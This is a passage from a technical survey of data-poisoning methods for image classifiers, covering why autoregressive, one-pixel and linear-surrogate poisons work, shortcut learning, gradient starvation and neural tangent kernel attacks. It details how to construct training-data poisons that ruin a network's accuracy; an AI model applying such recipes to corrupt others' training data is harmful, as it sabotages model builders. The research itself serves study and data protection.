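The cause seems to be data augmentation. A standard training recipe shifts each image by a few random pixels and mirrors about half of the images. A one-pixel shift misaligns a pattern in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated, but if the pattern consists of 8 by 8 patches, a sideways shift of two pixels leaves three-quarters of each patch in place. Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because they make neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in natural images. This may also partly explain why four-region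 noise has a much lower peak test accuracy than per-pixel noise.

Perturbation size is another problem for the hypothesis. Halving every perturbation doesn't change whether a linear classifier can separate them, but it can greatly increase the victim network's accuracy. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, a ResNet-18 trained with class-wise per-pixel noise reached 18.45% accuracy. With the noise at half strength, it reached 93.76%, no worse than with clean data. Halving four-region noise raised accuracy from 20.75% to 57.48%. The perturbation's strength relative to the photograph matters because the network has to detect the perturbation within the photograph.

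Linear separability is also too common among poisons to be useful for ranking them. Class-wise perturbations are always linearly separable if each class has a different one, because assigning each perturbation to the nearest of ten fixed points is a linear rule. Yet class-wise low-frequency noise with an 8 by 8 block was among the weaker poisons by peak test accuracy.

A graded measure might be expected to do better. Ren and colleagues defined one that compares the spread within classes to the distance between them:

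$$\text{CSD}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s perturbations from their centre, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. Lower values mean better separation. A class-wise poison has no spread within classes, so it scores 0, the best possible value, whether its noise is strong or weak, smooth or grainy. The measure is useful as an objective for generating sample-wise noise, as Ren and colleagues intended, but it can't explain why class-wise noises differ so much.

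### Autoregressive noise

The best evidence that separability is also unnecessary comes from autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value is a fixed combination of its neighbours' values. To fill one colour channel, the poisoner first draws random numbers for the top two rows and the left two columns. A 3 by 3 window then slides across the image from left to right and from top to bottom. At each position, the eight values already in the window determine the ninth:

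$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

Finally, the poisoner discards the random rows and columns and scales the rest to the required size. Each class has its own set of coefficients $\beta$ for each colour channel, which makes 30 sets for CIFAR-10. Perturbations within a class follow the same rules but start from different random numbers, so they look different.

The coefficients come from a random search. The poisoner draws eight random numbers, rescales them to sum to one, and checks that the new rule is different enough from the earlier ones. Rearranging the equation gives a simple test for which rule produced a perturbation:

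$$\beta_1x_{t-1}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}-x_t=0.$$

A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, over an image. If a filter's nine weights are a rule's eight coefficients and −1, its output is exactly zero everywhere on noise generated by that rule. A network can therefore identify the class by finding the filters with the weakest response. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* demonstrates this using a three-layer network that has hand-set weights and classifies the perturbations perfectly without training. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say two layers are enough.

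A linear classifier cannot apply such a test. The starting numbers are as likely to form any given pattern as its negative, and the rule preserves this symmetry, so $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely perturbations for the same class. A weight vector that gives one of them a high score gives the other a low score. Each class's perturbations also average to roughly zero, so the class centres nearly coincide. A convolutional network avoids the problem because it can measure the size of a filter's response and ignore the sign.

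Sandoval-Segura and colleagues confirmed the difference in 2023. They fitted linear classifiers to the perturbations alone and then to the poisoned images, and trained a ResNet-18 on each poison.

| Poison | Linear fit to perturbations | Linear fit to poisoned images | ResNet-18 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | not applicable | 53.94% | 94.37% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 24.56% |
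| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 100% | 100% | 25.75% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 100% | 77.21% | 26.86% |
| Error-maximising | 100% | 62.40% | 7.96% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 100% | 31.48% | 40.78% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 13.77% |

The linear classifier fitted 53.88% of the clean images in the separate run that compared them with perturbations, so autoregressive perturbations are less linearly separable than ordinary photographs. Yet they are the second most effective poison in the table. When Liu and colleagues swapped these perturbations between images, the victim's prediction matched the perturbation's label 99.52% of the time. The network had clearly learned the noise as a shortcut, even though a linear rule can't describe it well.

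The middle column of figures is equally hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A victim trains on whole images, and those from the two strongest poisons are barely more separable than clean images, if at all. Images from the neural tangent attack are much less separable than clean ones, although their perturbations are perfectly separable on their own.

Autoregressive noise was designed to be easy to learn, on the reasoning that ordinary networks will easily learn any signal that a simple convolutional network can classify perfectly. This doesn't follow, because gradient descent may be slow to find good weights even when they exist. The noise is simple to describe and ends up dominating training, but the high peak test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on it suggests that the network takes several epochs to learn it.

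### One pixel

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu and colleagues changed a single pixel in each training photograph, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. The change can be as large as the colour scale allows, so it can exceed the usual 8/255 limit.

For each class, they tried all 1,024 positions and the eight colours whose red, green and blue components are each either 0 or 1, which gives 8,192 options. They chose the option with the highest value of

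$$G=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\operatorname{Var}[\Delta]},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total change to the pixel's three colour components, and the mean and variance are over the images in the class. A high value means that the new colour differs from the original by a large and consistent amount. The search took about 30 seconds, and the poison left a ResNet-18 at 15.56% and a DenseNet-121 at 11.45%.

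With these perturbations, the position of the altered pixel alone is enough to separate the classes. But this is equally true when each class is given a random position and colour, which left accuracy at 50.67% on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. The searched pixels do more harm because they stand out more reliably from the photographs around them. Separability measured on the perturbations alone does not capture this difference, and neither does the size of a perturbation.

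Wu and colleagues also varied position and colour separately. Accuracy was 46.22% with a fixed position and random colours, and 85.34% with a fixed colour and varying positions. It is a little surprising that fixing the position lowered accuracy more, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and should find a colour easier to detect than a location. One possible reason is that black and white pixels are common in photographs, so the colour of a single pixel is weak evidence of the class unless the network also uses its position.

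How well a poison works also depends on the training recipe. Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square of each image, raised accuracy on the one-pixel poison from 15.56% to 61.68%, probably because the square sometimes hides the altered pixel, and then the network can lower its loss only by learning from the picture. Error-minimising noise covers the whole image, and Cutout raised accuracy on it only from 19.58% to 25.83%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with worst-case small perturbations added, restored accuracy to 83.02% on error-minimising noise. On the one-pixel poison, accuracy was only 11.08%, probably because small perturbations can't cancel such a large change to one pixel.

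### Poisons made with a linear classifier

The idea of linear separability is still influential, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues built a poison directly on it. Their method, perturbation-induced linearisation, uses a linear classifier $f$ as its surrogate. They first train $f$ on clean images and freeze it. They then adjust each perturbation over 30 small steps, clipping it to 8/255, to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big).$$

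The first part is the cross-entropy loss when $f$ classifies the perturbation alone, so minimising it makes the perturbation a clear signal for the label $y$. The second part measures how far the surrogate's prediction for the altered image is from the uniform distribution $u$. Minimising this hides what a linear classifier could have learned from the picture. The published image is $x-\delta$, so the victim learns to associate $-\delta$ with the label, which works just as well. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9.

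The poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77% and that of four other convolutional architectures to between 14.05% and 20.32%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.00% to 2.26%, so it also works on larger images.

Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the loss separately. Accuracy under ordinary augmentation was 13.12% with only the label signal and 90.71% with only the part that hides the picture. Almost all of the harm therefore comes from adding a shortcut, and removing the features that a linear classifier uses does very little to a deep network. This is good evidence for the shortcut explanation in general and confirms that linearly separable noise can be very effective in the right form.

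Liu and colleagues argue that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. To test this, they used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every colour value of a test image by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The method computes these directions only once, at the original image, so it should work best if the network's response is close to linear. They took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity.

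A shift of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points when half of the training images were poisoned, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained only on the clean half. All eight poisons tested this way increased the drop, by 9.60 to 25.44 points.

The results show that poisoned networks are more fragile, but they are weak evidence of linearity. A network can lose accuracy under small shifts because its output changes steeply or because its decision boundaries lie close to the images, and neither requires the network to be linear. A simpler explanation is that a network that has learned to identify classes from shifts of 8/255 must be sensitive to faint patterns, and the fast gradient sign method adds such patterns.

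Liu and colleagues' other measurement also shows greater sensitivity rather than a change in linearity. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its input, and found that poisoning increased its singular values. The largest grew by about 5%, while the smallest more than doubled. A linear function has the same Jacobian for every input, so a test of linearity would have to measure how much the Jacobian varies between images.

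The pattern across poisons doesn't fit the claim well either. At a shift of 1/255, the method designed to induce linearity ranked only fifth of the eight, with 16.40 extra points, while autoregressive noise, the one poison known not to be linearly separable, ranked second with 25.15. Self-ensemble protection, which computes perturbations from several saved versions of a surrogate, produced the smallest increase, although it left the lowest accuracy of the eight under ordinary augmentation. When less of the data was poisoned, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. With Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise on 20% of images, the network lost 28.12 points, compared with 31.19 for the network trained only on clean images.

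In the main comparison, a network trained with half of its images poisoned by perturbation-induced linearisation still classified 89.73% of clean test images correctly, so whatever changed inside it did not prevent it from learning from the pictures themselves. Networks trained entirely on poisoned data may well become more linear, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Simple for the network at hand

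Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) suggest that simplicity describes effective perturbations better than linear separability does. The evidence supports this if "simple" means easy for a particular network to learn with a particular training recipe. The clearest support comes from *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, which reports test accuracy for several architectures trained on the same CIFAR-10 poisons.

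| Victim network | Per-pixel noise, class-wise | 4 regions, class-wise | Autoregressive, sample-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 9.96% | 24.21% | 14.90% |
| GoogLeNet | 12.53% | 25.25% | 9.24% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.45% | 20.75% | 11.75% |
| MobileNet | 46.61% | 22.23% | 15.17% |
| Vision transformer | 74.47% | 35.18% | 19.66% |
| VGG-19 | 81.98% | 25.39% | 12.35% |
| EfficientNet | 86.89% | 18.64% | 13.47% |

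The per-pixel perturbations are equally separable for every network in the table, but the victims' accuracies range from chance level to 87%. Architecture doesn't fully determine accuracy either. Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet-121 kept most of its accuracy on noise of this kind, so the training recipe or chance must also have a large influence.

Some training methods can remove a shortcut altogether. When Liu and colleagues converted the training images to greyscale, accuracy on Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise rose from 23.92% to 82.79%, because much of the noise's information was in its colours. With their own linear poison, accuracy in greyscale was still only 17.01%. Ren and colleagues trained a network on error-minimising noise without labels, by teaching it to match two altered versions of the same image, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The poison lowered accuracy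 by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with a fall from 93.8% to 14.7% in ordinary training, because a perturbation that predicts the label has no special value when the network isn't trained to predict labels.

This broader notion risks circularity, because one could call any successful poison simple after the fact. Simplicity therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on the victim's accuracy on clean images. One candidate is learning speed. Another, from Wu and colleagues, is how far a network's parameters have moved from their random starting values when training accuracy first reaches 90%. This distance was much smaller for the one-pixel poison than for clean data. A network trained on clean images also classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so parameters that worked for both kinds of image existed, but gradient descent reached the shortcut first.

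## Why a feature learned early keeps the network from learning the real one

A perturbation of 8/255 leaves the photograph intact, so a network trained on a poison could learn the frog as well as the noise pattern on top of it. The usual explanation of why it mostly doesn't has four steps:

1. Both the shortcut and the core features predict the labels in the training data.
2. The network learns the shortcut first.
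3. Once it has, the loss is small, so little gradient is left for learning anything else.
4. The core features therefore stay weak, and the network fails on clean images, which contain nothing else it could use.

This is about right for some poisons. For others the second or the fourth step is false, and the poison ruins the network anyway.

### A model with two features

A very small model shows how much of the argument follows from arithmetic alone. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and give each training example two coordinates, a shortcut $ay$ and a core feature $by$. A linear model multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results, so its output is $my$, where $m = aw_1+bw_2$. The output is exactly right when $m=1$. Under the squared loss $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

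$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=a(1-m),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=b(1-m),\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(1-m).$$

If both weights start at zero, then

$$m(t)=1-e^{-(a^2+b^2)t},\qquad \text{core's share of the output}=\frac{bw_2}{m}=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the model learns at a rate of 10, compared with 1 on clean data, where $a=0$. The core feature ends up supplying a tenth of the output instead of all of it. A stronger shortcut makes learning faster and the core feature's share smaller, the pattern Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported in 2022.

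Here the size of $a$ makes the model learn the shortcut quickly and also leaves the core feature with a small share of the weight, so the speed doesn't cause the small share. The weights keep the same 3 to 1 ratio throughout training, which means the model learns the core feature alongside the shortcut and stopping early would not help.

Without noise, the poisoned model still classifies every clean example correctly. The shortcut coordinate is zero on a clean example, so the output is $0.1y$, which is small but has the right sign. Now suppose that both coordinates also vary at random, in training and test data alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model trained on clean data then classifies about 98% of clean examples correctly. The poisoned model classifies only about 74% correctly, because it still gives the shortcut coordinate three times the weight of the real one, and on clean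 examples the shortcut coordinate contains only noise.

A second layer turns the difference in strength into a difference in timing. Let each weight be the product of two adjustable numbers that both start at 0.01. Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, so growth is exponential, and the shortcut's growth rate is three times the core's. By the time the shortcut weight reaches about 1/3, which is enough to fit the labels, the core weight has risen only from 0.0001 to 0.0015. The core's share is then 0.15% rather than 10%, and ordinary variation between images would swamp it. (With noise in the training data the loss never quite reaches zero, so the core weight would keep creeping up, but far more slowly.)

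*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) traces this pattern to 2014, when exact solutions for deep linear networks showed long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. The wait before a jump grows as the starting weights shrink, logarithmically in two-layer networks and as a power law in deeper ones, so depth should widen the gap between a strong feature and a weak one.

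### Predictive features and available ones

The labels in these poisons are correct, so the core features still predict them. In a fully poisoned training set, a shortcut that is different for each class also predicts them, without exception. Natural shortcuts are less consistent. In Waterbirds, a standard test set for shortcut learning, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, and the other 5% produce large errors in any network that relies on the background. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual neurons in networks trained on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label. Occasional large gradient updates reset the neurons' growing use of colour, presumably when the network got an exception wrong.

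A network can rely on a feature because it is easy to extract, even when another feature predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it from the input. They made images containing a circle and a square, each coloured according to the value of one feature. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and this preference grew with the difference in size. When the circle's feature was four times as available as the square's, the network relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when it was the less predictive of the two.

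Most of the effective poisons are equally predictive because their perturbations identify the class of every training image, so differences in the harm they do must come mainly from availability. One-region noise is less predictive because some classes share a colour. Per-pixel noise identifies the class perfectly, but it is less available to a convolutional network than four large squares are.

Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models have little bias towards available features, but that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units is enough to create one, and more layers increase it. Poisons also seem to harm shallow networks less. The linear model above did favour the stronger feature, which took nine-tenths of the output, because of a difference in the noise. Hermann and colleagues made a feature more available by enlarging its signal and noise together, which a linear model can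 undo with a smaller weight. A poisoner adds signal without adding noise, so the bias appears even in a linear model.

### Which feature comes first

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most resembles poisoning. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that every image in one class had a zero above a car and every image in the other had a one above a truck. Four convolutional architectures learned to classify these images perfectly. The networks did no better than guessing when the researchers swapped the digits at random, but their accuracy did not change when the researchers swapped the photographs instead. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the cars and trucks alone.

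Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. In their experiments on artificial data, the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use a feature, the simpler the feature is. Networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than on complicated ones that were always right.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that experiments like these use half-artificial images because nobody has a general definition of a feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment and found that the networks don't ignore the photograph entirely, since the highest-ranked directions they had learned respond to it. A network can apparently learn about cars and trucks without this affecting its answers.

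*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the best current proof for a case in which the core feature really is harder to learn. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries are equal, so neither entry alone helps predict it. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The network has two layers and is trained with ordinary minibatch gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy.

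Training begins with a very short phase in which the signs of the weights line up with the shortcut. The shortcut's weight then grows exponentially and overtakes all the others. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently (with large margins), learning slows, while the core feature's weight is still tiny. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the finished network classifies nearly every example by the shortcut, so it is wrong on nearly all those where the shortcut disagrees with the label. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. If the third entry were random, as a poisoner's pattern effectively is in clean photographs, accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

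So nonlinear learning can cause this damage without the noise that the linear model needed. The proof assumes a nearly perfect shortcut, which a full poison provides. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when $\lambda$ is held constant, the network eventually learns the core feature too, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut.

Other recent theory gives conditions for which feature wins. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a theorem for very wide networks says that the shortcut grows faster at the start of training if

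$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. For a full poison $\alpha=1$, so the shortcut only has to be stronger. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) reaches a similar ordering through statistics. In its model, the number of examples needed to detect a feature is proportional to the inverse square of the feature's strength, so one that is three times as strong needs a ninth of the data.

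These results depend on the training method. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks usually learn simpler mappings faster, with correlations between complexity and learning time mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. It also reports that this relationship reverses for a ResNet trained on images with Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent. Networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learn features in parallel when the gradients are exact, but *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that the noise from small batches makes them learn features one at a time again.

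Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters around which the loss stays low, can even amplify weak features first. In one simulation in *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) with six features of increasing strength, the method amplified the third feature first, then the fourth, fifth and sixth in turn. Most poison experiments used plain gradient descent with momentum, so these findings don't undermine their results, but a poison's ranking might change under a different optimiser.

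The second step is also false for some poisons under the standard recipe. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs poisoned with per-pixel noise classifies two-thirds of clean test images correctly before its accuracy collapses, so it must have learned a good deal about the photographs before it came to rely on the noise.

### Local and low-frequency patterns

Several studies that Hermann and colleagues cite have found that convolutional networks tend to classify photographs by texture rather than shape, and by local detail rather than overall layout. A poisoner can exploit these biases, which the architecture makes likely. A filter in the first layer of a CIFAR ResNet-18 covers only 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies it at every position. Because texture repeats, a single filter can collect evidence for it all over the image, and the final layers average that evidence across positions. To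 recognise a shape, the network has to combine the outputs of many filters over several layers.

Smooth patterns also produce a stronger filter response than per-pixel noise. Suppose a filter adds up the nine values it covers. If every pixel in a patch is shifted by 8/255 in the same direction, the nine shifts add up to 72/255, with the same sign throughout the patch. Independent random shifts of ±8/255 mostly cancel. Their sum typically reaches only 24/255, and its sign changes from place to place, so averaging over positions removes most of what is left. A network can still learn per-pixel noise, but it needs filters that match the pattern in particular places.

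The frequency principle, which holds that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts, doesn't show that they prefer smooth image patterns, though people often cite it as support. In the principle, frequency means how rapidly the correct output changes as the input changes, whereas in an image it means how rapidly colour changes from one pixel to the next. A grainy noise pattern that always appears with the label "frog" is a high-frequency image, but the function linking it to the label is very simple. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists frequency as one of several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent, and *Context Staircase* (2026), a study of learning order in language models, warns that learning simple structures first doesn't make every task faster.

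*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes a test that provides better evidence. Filtering out some of the spatial frequencies in the training images badly degraded test performance. Convolutional networks clearly depend on such surface statistics. But smoothness alone doesn't make a strong poison, because low-frequency noise was a weaker poison than four flat squares with sharp edges.

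### How a small loss starves other features

The third step follows from the cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for the correct class is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. At the start of training on ten classes, $p$ is about 0.1 and the derivative is −0.9. When $p$ reaches 0.99, the derivative is −0.01. Errors of this size scale every gradient computed from an image, whichever feature made $p$ high. A shortcut that raises $p$ to 0.99 therefore reduces the learning signal for the frog's legs by a factor of about 90.

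The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which proved that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

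$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to the other. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, as long as the features overlap in the training examples. In a full poison the overlap is complete, because every image contains both the shortcut and the picture.

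The same paper also introduces spectral decoupling, a method meant to keep the gradient from shrinking toward zero. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$ on the network's raw outputs $\hat y$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. This stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. In the Coloured MNIST experiment, colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, and a network that saw only greyscale digits reached 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour when an image contained nothing else, but it had also learned the digit shapes, and its predictions usually matched the shape when shape and colour disagreed.

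This is good evidence for the third step, since the researchers changed the gradient and the core feature recovered. The remedy might not work on a poison, though, because they tuned the penalty using the test images. The training set also contained many digits with misleading colours, so learning shapes helped the network fit it.

Starvation is also only part of the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves that making the penalty very strong in a linear network gives the same decision boundary as training with squared loss, and that this boundary still favours the shortcut. Similarly, in the two-feature model, a penalty on the output shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so the core feature's share stays at one tenth.

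In Lim and colleagues' model, a larger feature is learned faster but can end up with a smaller weight, because it needs less weight to produce the same output. Learning speed therefore isn't a general measure of how much a feature matters in the finished network. The result doesn't carry over directly to poisoned images, because each of those contains both the shortcut and the real feature, whereas each training example in the model belongs to a cluster, and the clusters can have separate features.

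The timing is also earlier than the third step suggests. With small starting weights, neurons first turn towards a few directions while the loss barely moves, and then the loss falls. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2023) traces this through an entire training run of a two-layer network on very simple data. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) uses the same two phases to explain why networks that adapt their features too strongly can generalise worse, even on clean data.

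*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes learning as a repeated cycle in which dormant neurons move towards whichever feature is most useful for reducing the remaining error, and the active neurons then fit that feature. If the first feature removes nearly all the error, little remains for dormant neurons to reduce by learning a second. On this account, a shortcut can shape the network well before the training loss drops below 0.5, the threshold Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used to measure learning speed in 2022. The theory covers shallow networks with small starting weights, so its timing may not hold for a ResNet-18.

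### What poisoned networks know

If the whole argument were correct, a poisoned network would contain little useful information about photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this directly in 2023 by refitting only the last layer on clean images. The table shows the best result from any epoch for each of four architectures.

| Poison used to train the frozen layers | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
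|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Error-maximising | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |
| Per-pixel noise, class-wise | 66.79% | 72.08% | 62.19% | 55.58% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 57.12% | 56.03% | 61.24% | 60.53% |
| 4 regions, class-wise | 48.09% | 43.29% | 48.65% | 52.60% |
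| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 43.31% | 40.86% | 58.22% | 50.95% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |

Error-minimising noise fits the argument best. On the three convolutional networks, the class-wise version leaves features worse than random ones, and the sample-wise version leaves features slightly better or worse than random ones. These poisons also have low peak test accuracy, as one would expect if the network never learned much about the pictures. Four-region noise has an even lower peak but leaves somewhat better features, so a low peak doesn't guarantee poor features.

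When a ResNet-18 trains on data poisoned with autoregressive noise, it learns useful features in the first few epochs and later training damages them, as also happens with per-pixel noise. Gradient starvation alone can't explain this damage, because a feature that receives no gradient should stop improving but shouldn't get worse.

Weight decay may partly explain why the network loses useful features, because it shrinks every parameter at each step unless the gradient counteracts this. With the settings in this experiment, a weight that receives no gradient loses about 18% of its size per epoch early in training, and about a seventh remains after ten epochs. Normalisation layers partly cancel changes in scale, so the real effect may be smaller. The network may also overwrite the useful features as it gets better at detecting the noise. Training on the same poisons without weight decay would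 help separate these two explanations.

Error-maximising poisons and neural tangent generalisation attacks are counterexamples to the fourth step. When a ResNet-18 trains on either one, its features keep improving throughout training, but its accuracy on clean images stays low. For error-maximising poisons, this fits Fowl and colleagues' cat-and-dog explanation, in which the network learns real features but connects them to the wrong classes.

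The architecture and the photographs also affect how much a network learns from poisoned data. A vision transformer learned features at least seven points better than random from every poison tested, including the error-minimising ones. A VGG-16 trained on images with autoregressive noise learned features barely better than random, although a ResNet-18 learned useful ones from the same poison. On photographs of house numbers, the features a ResNet-18 learned from images with per-pixel noise gave 27.35% accuracy, below the 32.05% from random weights, while those it learned from the error-maximising poison gave 87.06%.

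## Neural tangent generalisation attacks

The method in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) has a setting, $t$, for how far into training the poison should do its harm. Most poisoning methods don't control how quickly a network learns the perturbations. Yuan and Wu compared the damage from poisons made with six values of $t$, so their results are unusually direct evidence about timing. The method uses a formula that predicts what a very wide network will output at any point in training, so the poisoner never has to train one.

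### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. Under the neural tangent kernel (NTK), two images are similar if a training step on one changes the network's output for the other.

Take a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$, and train it on one image $x'$ with label $y'$ and the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x')-y')^2$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

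$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

If the step is small, the output for some other image $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\,k(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-y'\big),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $k$ is the NTK. When $k(x,x')$ is large and positive, correcting the output for $x'$ pushes the output for $x$ in the same direction. When it is zero, training on $x'$ has no immediate effect on the output for $x$. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the kernel is $x\cdot x'$.

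In an ordinary network, the kernel $k$ changes during training because the gradients depend on the parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting parameters and stays constant throughout training. Roughly speaking, a very wide network has so many parameters that each one barely has to change. In one of their experiments, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps in a network 500 units wide, but hardly changed in one 10,000 units wide.

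Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a wide enough network behaves throughout training like its first-order Taylor expansion around its initial parameters. This expansion is linear in the parameters but usually not in the pixels, so the boundaries between classes can still be curved.

### The prediction at time t

With a constant kernel, one can solve the training process exactly. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all $n$ training images, with entries $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$. Let $y$ be the list of labels and $r(t)$ the list of errors, output minus label, at time $t$. If the steps are very small, then

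$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta K\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(t)=e^{-\eta Kt}\,r(0).$$

A new network's outputs are random but average zero over possible starting parameters, so on average $r(0)=-y$. Now take an image $x$ outside the training set, and let $k_x$ be the list of its similarities to the training images. Its output changes at the rate $-\eta\,k_x^\top r(t)$. Adding up these changes from the start of training to time $t$ gives

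$$\bar f_t(x)=k_x^\top K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\,y.$$

For ten classes, $y$ becomes a table with one column per class, and the formula applies to each column separately. Predicting the outputs at step one million takes the same amount of computation as predicting them at step one. Yuan and Wu compared the formula with a real fully connected network for 10,000 steps, on clean and on poisoned data, and the formula's accuracy curve stayed close to the network's in both cases.

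### Eigenvalues and learning speed

The formula also shows why a network learns some patterns before others. The matrix $K$ has $n$ eigenvectors $v_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. An eigenvector assigns a number to every training image, so one can think of it as a pattern across the dataset, for example positive for pictures with a blue background and negative for the rest. The part of the error that lies along $v_i$ shrinks independently of all the others:

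$$r_i(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,r_i(0).$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 for one pattern and 0.001 for another, 50 steps remove 99.3% of the error along the first and 4.9% along the second. Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was nearly constant across the digits, so a wide network would learn the average output about 42 times as fast as it would learn anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

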